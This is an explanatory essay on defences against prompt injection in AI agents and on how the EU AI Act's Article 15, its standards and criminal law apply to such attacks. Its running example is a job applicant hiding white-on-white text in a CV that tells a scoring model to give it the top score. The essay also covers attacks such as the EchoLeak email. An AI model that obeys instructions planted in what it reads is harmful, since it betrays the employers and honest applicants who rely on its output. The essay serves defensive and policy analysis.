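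No filter can guarantee that it will catch every attack, because the words alone may not show whether a sentence is an attack, as with the EchoLeak email. Most filters are also models themselves, so they make mistakes. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. CaMeL avoids this weakness for actions outside the plan, because the program has no step for forwarding the inbox, however many messages the attacker sends.

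The cleaning filter in the AgentDojo table matched CaMeL's zero successful attacks and completed far more tasks. But it let through 16.3% of attacks on another benchmark, partly because some of them looked harmless. Defences tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. GPT-5.5, with no added defence, resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test but did much worse against the persistent attackers in the Gray Swan test.

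Filters may still be the better choice for low-stakes work. On newly written attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks and kept 90% of tasks working, while CaMeL let through 2.5% and kept 27.5% of tasks working.

Asking the user for approval works only if the user pays attention. Microsoft argues that constant requests for approval scale poorly and make people less vigilant. CaMeL's developers also warn of user fatigue, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Approvals are more useful when they are rare. FIDES requires approval only when an action would break a rule, such as by showing data to someone new.

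Least permissions means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes advice from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud business. They recommend refusing every tool call that no rule allows and letting an agent look up only what its user could. In *SecureClaw*'s test, Progent, a system of this kind, completed 59 of 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but 24 of 629 attacks on it succeeded.

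It also matters who writes the permissions. Progent has the agent's own model write them, and Xu and colleagues found that such permissions let attacks through on 14 of their 15 models. People or fixed software should therefore set the limits, but even good limits don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take.

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warned against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning and recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of the three in one session. Meta expands the third to include the ability to change or delete things, so its rule covers more than data theft. An email assistant could comply, for example, by writing only to trusted recipients.

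In the example of Bob's document, the Rule of Two requires a person to approve the request every time, because the assistant reads notes that others can edit, opens private files and sends an email. CaMeL examines each value instead of restricting the whole session, so it can send the document without asking if its records show that the recipient may read it. However, a developer can apply the Rule of Two today just by choosing an agent's tools carefully.

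Meta itself says the rule is not sufficient, because a user may approve a bad action without checking it. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, calls it a helpful heuristic in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), but says researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. He adds that lists of approved commands have sometimes helped attackers, because the lists already included the commands they needed.

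Developers can combine these defences, as Google does in Gemini with training and several other layers. I would save the strictest designs for jobs where a mistake is expensive and the steps hardly vary, such as paying suppliers, because a fixed plan is not much of a limitation there. An assistant that only summarises public web pages can manage with training, a filter and no access to private data.

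## The EU AI Act's rule on resistance to attack

Developers can choose whether to adopt a design like CaMeL. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will limit that choice. Article 15 requires certain AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. Nobody has to comply yet, because a postponement took effect in July 2026, six days before the rule was due to apply.

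### Which systems the rule covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces, marking exams, checking credit or hiring. It can also be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, if an outside body has to assess that product.

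Most of the systems attacked in the cases so far belong to neither group. An office assistant like Copilot is not high-risk when it summarises email, and neither is a coding agent. Cars and drones are in a separate part of Annex I, where Article 15 does not apply directly. EU lawmakers expect vehicle and aviation laws to include similar requirements in time, but for now a car that obeys a fake road sign does not put its maker in breach of Article 15. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and the equipment it runs on, and is the part of the Act most relevant to stolen weights.

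### What makers must do

The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which gives the full text, lists five dangers specific to AI: data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components (model poisoning), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality (such as extracting personal details from the training data) and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, makers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the system must maintain its level of security throughout its life.

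Prompt injection is not on the list, but makers probably still have to protect against it. The list is only a minimum, and prompt injection probably counts as an input designed to make the model make a mistake, which is on the list.

A bigger problem is that the Act doesn't specify how much resistance to attack a system needs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in the provisions and a mismatch between their terms and those of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" both for coping with ordinary changes, such as a new kind of camera, and for withstanding deliberate manipulation. The Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, under "cybersecurity". This separation matters because the Commission must encourage benchmarks, and the Act expressly names accuracy and robustness for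 these but not cybersecurity, where a shared test would be most useful.

### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rule's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

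Older systems get even more time. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage improvements. If regulators consider it a significant change, replacing an ageing language model with one that resists injections better might bring a maker's product under the full Act, while a competitor that changes nothing stays exempt.

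### How a maker shows compliance

For most uses in Annex III, the maker assesses its own system, writes the technical documentation and declares that the system complies. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

Makers can rely on technical standards instead of working out for themselves what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards, and the European Commission checks them against the Act. If the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following that standard meets the matching requirement, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

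CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop and check its systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and it took legal effect on 14 October.

The cybersecurity standard written for Article 15 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out measures for each of the five dangers, organised under the same five verbs as the Act. It also covers poisoning tests, adversarial tests, and "red-team" exercises in which testers play the attacker. It gives about one page to threats to generative models, including language models, and no more than that to the criteria for passing, which leaves little room for numerical limits on different kinds of system.

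As of June 2026, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If the Commission's review takes 94 days, as it did for the first standard, the standard will take legal effect in mid-April, leaving makers about seven and a half months before the deadline.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that, if the first consultation goes well, skips the final vote and leaves comments from that consultation for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, makers could gain legal protection by following a text with known, uncorrected faults.

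The Digital Omnibus also points to another route. A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers ordinary software flaws, so its assessors would need to examine AI-specific flaws closely.

### A CV with hidden text

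Suppose a company sells a tool that uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant adds a line to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to give it the top score. A recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model reads the instruction.

The tool is clearly high-risk, because Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is still a main basis for their decisions. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald also warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification. A tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, although hidden keywords could also affect which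 candidates appear in its search results.

Neither the Act nor the Commission has prescribed measures for this case. The table gives one plausible set.

| Duty | What the maker could do |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent | Give the model only the text that a person would see on the page |
| Detect | Compare the visible text with everything in the file and flag differences |
| Respond | Send flagged CVs to a recruiter and warn other customers about a new trick |
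| Resolve | Correct the tool and rescore the CVs it has already ranked |
| Control | Score each CV separately, so that one applicant's text can't lower a rival's score |

The first two measures would stop hidden white text with little effort. They wouldn't stop an applicant who puts a manipulative sentence in plain view in the middle of a long list of publications. Separating instructions from data, as CaMeL does, would not help much either. It keeps planted text from triggering actions, but this applicant only wants a better score, which is the model's normal output.

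The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists the employer's duties. The employer must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to overrule the tool, monitor how the tool works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a serious enough risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the maker and the authorities. The employer is responsible for the suitability of input data only when it controls that data, and it does not control what applicants write.

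The applicant may not be an "unauthorised third party", since the employer invited the CV. The sensible reading is that the invitation covers applying for the job but not manipulating the score, though no court has ruled on this. The line between manipulation and self-promotion is also unclear, because every CV is an attempt to influence its reader.

Nor is it clear how many successful attacks a compliant tool may allow. For illustration, suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and 2% of them hide instructions:

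2,000 × 0.02 = 40 manipulated CVs

If half of these attacks work, the cheating applicants could fill a shortlist of 20. If 5% work, two cheating applicants get through and displace two honest ones. The second tool is better, but Article 15 doesn't settle whether it is good enough.

The maker may also depend on a company it can't control, because many such tools run on a rented model. From December 2027, the Act will require a written agreement under which the model's supplier provides the information and technical access the maker needs, and breaking this rule could then lead to a fine. An employer who pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking may be worse off. The employer could legally become the maker of a high-risk system by giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and the chatbot's developer won't have to help if it has clearly ruled out such uses.

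### Fines and compensation

A maker that breaches Article 15 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to an employer that neglects its own duties. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms. A small company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. Giving false information to the authorities carries a separate fine.

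Fines go to public funds, not to the applicants who lost their places. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which also lists a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

The EU's new product liability directive gives victims a stronger claim against makers in some cases. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows a product to be found defective because of poor security. A maker's liability isn't reduced because a hacker also contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient injured by a hijacked medical device but not a rejected job applicant.

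### Voluntary guidance

Companies that want to prepare before 2027 can use the 2025 NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its answers or extracting private information. It also describes the known defences and their limits, so it is a good basis for deciding what to test, but following it gives a company no legal protection.

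The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is closer to a checklist than Article 15 is. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old data and models, and it names indirect prompt injection as a risk, which the article does not. The European standards body ETSI then turned the code into a 16-page standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which does not cover systems that academics build purely for research. ETSI's standard has no official status under the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that support the Act.

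Like the 1975 Asilomar guidelines that Kurzweil took as a model, these documents are voluntary. But a customer can make them binding by writing them into a contract, and an employer buying a CV tool today has little else to rely on.

### Is hiding text a crime?

The AI Act puts duties on makers and users but sets no penalty for attackers. Criminal law has to deal with them, and much of it assumes that they break into a system.

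The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Robert T. Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, was the first person convicted under it. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, reasoning that he had not used the mail and finger services for anything related to their intended function. By contrast, someone who hides instructions on a public web page never connects to the victim's computer. The victim's AI agent visits and reads the page, as it is intended to do.

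Kumar, Albert and Penney asked in 2024 whether attacks on language models through prompts violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* makes it harder for prosecutors to argue that they do. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court reasoned that a public website has no gate. On this view, a stranger who posts planted instructions in an open comment section, or a job applicant who includes them in a CV uploaded by invitation, has not passed any barrier.

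Another part of the statute fits better. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits information or a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data. A hidden instruction that makes an agent delete files could qualify, but one that only raises a CV's score would be much harder to bring under this provision. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, which would be difficult if a website owner wanted to annoy AI crawlers or make a joke.

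Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, partly under the same statute, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. That case involved someone typing prompts directly into the product, so it would not resolve the question of text on a public page.

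EU law has a similar gap. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish illegal access when the attacker gets past a security measure. An email attack like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's filters, might meet that test, while a page read by an agent with no filter might not. Fraud law is an alternative when money is involved, as with the planted $5,000 payment. Britain's Fraud Act of 2006 covers false statements made to a machine, but even that law fits the instruction in the CV poorly, because "give this CV the top score" is a command and not a false statement.

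Even a well-drafted criminal offence would not deter attackers who are anonymous or work for a hostile state. This is a practical reason to put duties on makers, who can be located and can change the product.

### Is the duty empty or unfair?

Critics can object to Article 15 whether it is read strictly or loosely. If makers must stop every attack, the rule is unfair, because nobody can do that for a language model that reads text from strangers. If they need only do what they themselves judge "appropriate", the rule may require nothing they weren't already doing.

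The usual reply is that the measures only have to be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. The law firm Lewis Silkin makes this point, and so does a recital, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule to data protection in 2023, after hackers had stolen the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. If the court reads Article 15 in the same way, a maker won't be liable just because one CV fooled its tool, but it will need records of what it tested and why it thought that was enough.

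This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is unfair, but it only partly answers the charge that the rule is empty. The rule does require something, whatever "appropriate" turns out to mean. A maker that can't prevent every injection can still keep logs, investigate reports and rescore the affected applicants, and an authority can check whether it did.

The rule's further effect depends largely on whether the tests include attackers who adapt. The draft standard has a section on what testers should assume an attacker knows, which is promising. But if the final version accepts results from tests that use only old attacks, a maker could comply with it and still sell a tool that any determined applicant can fool.
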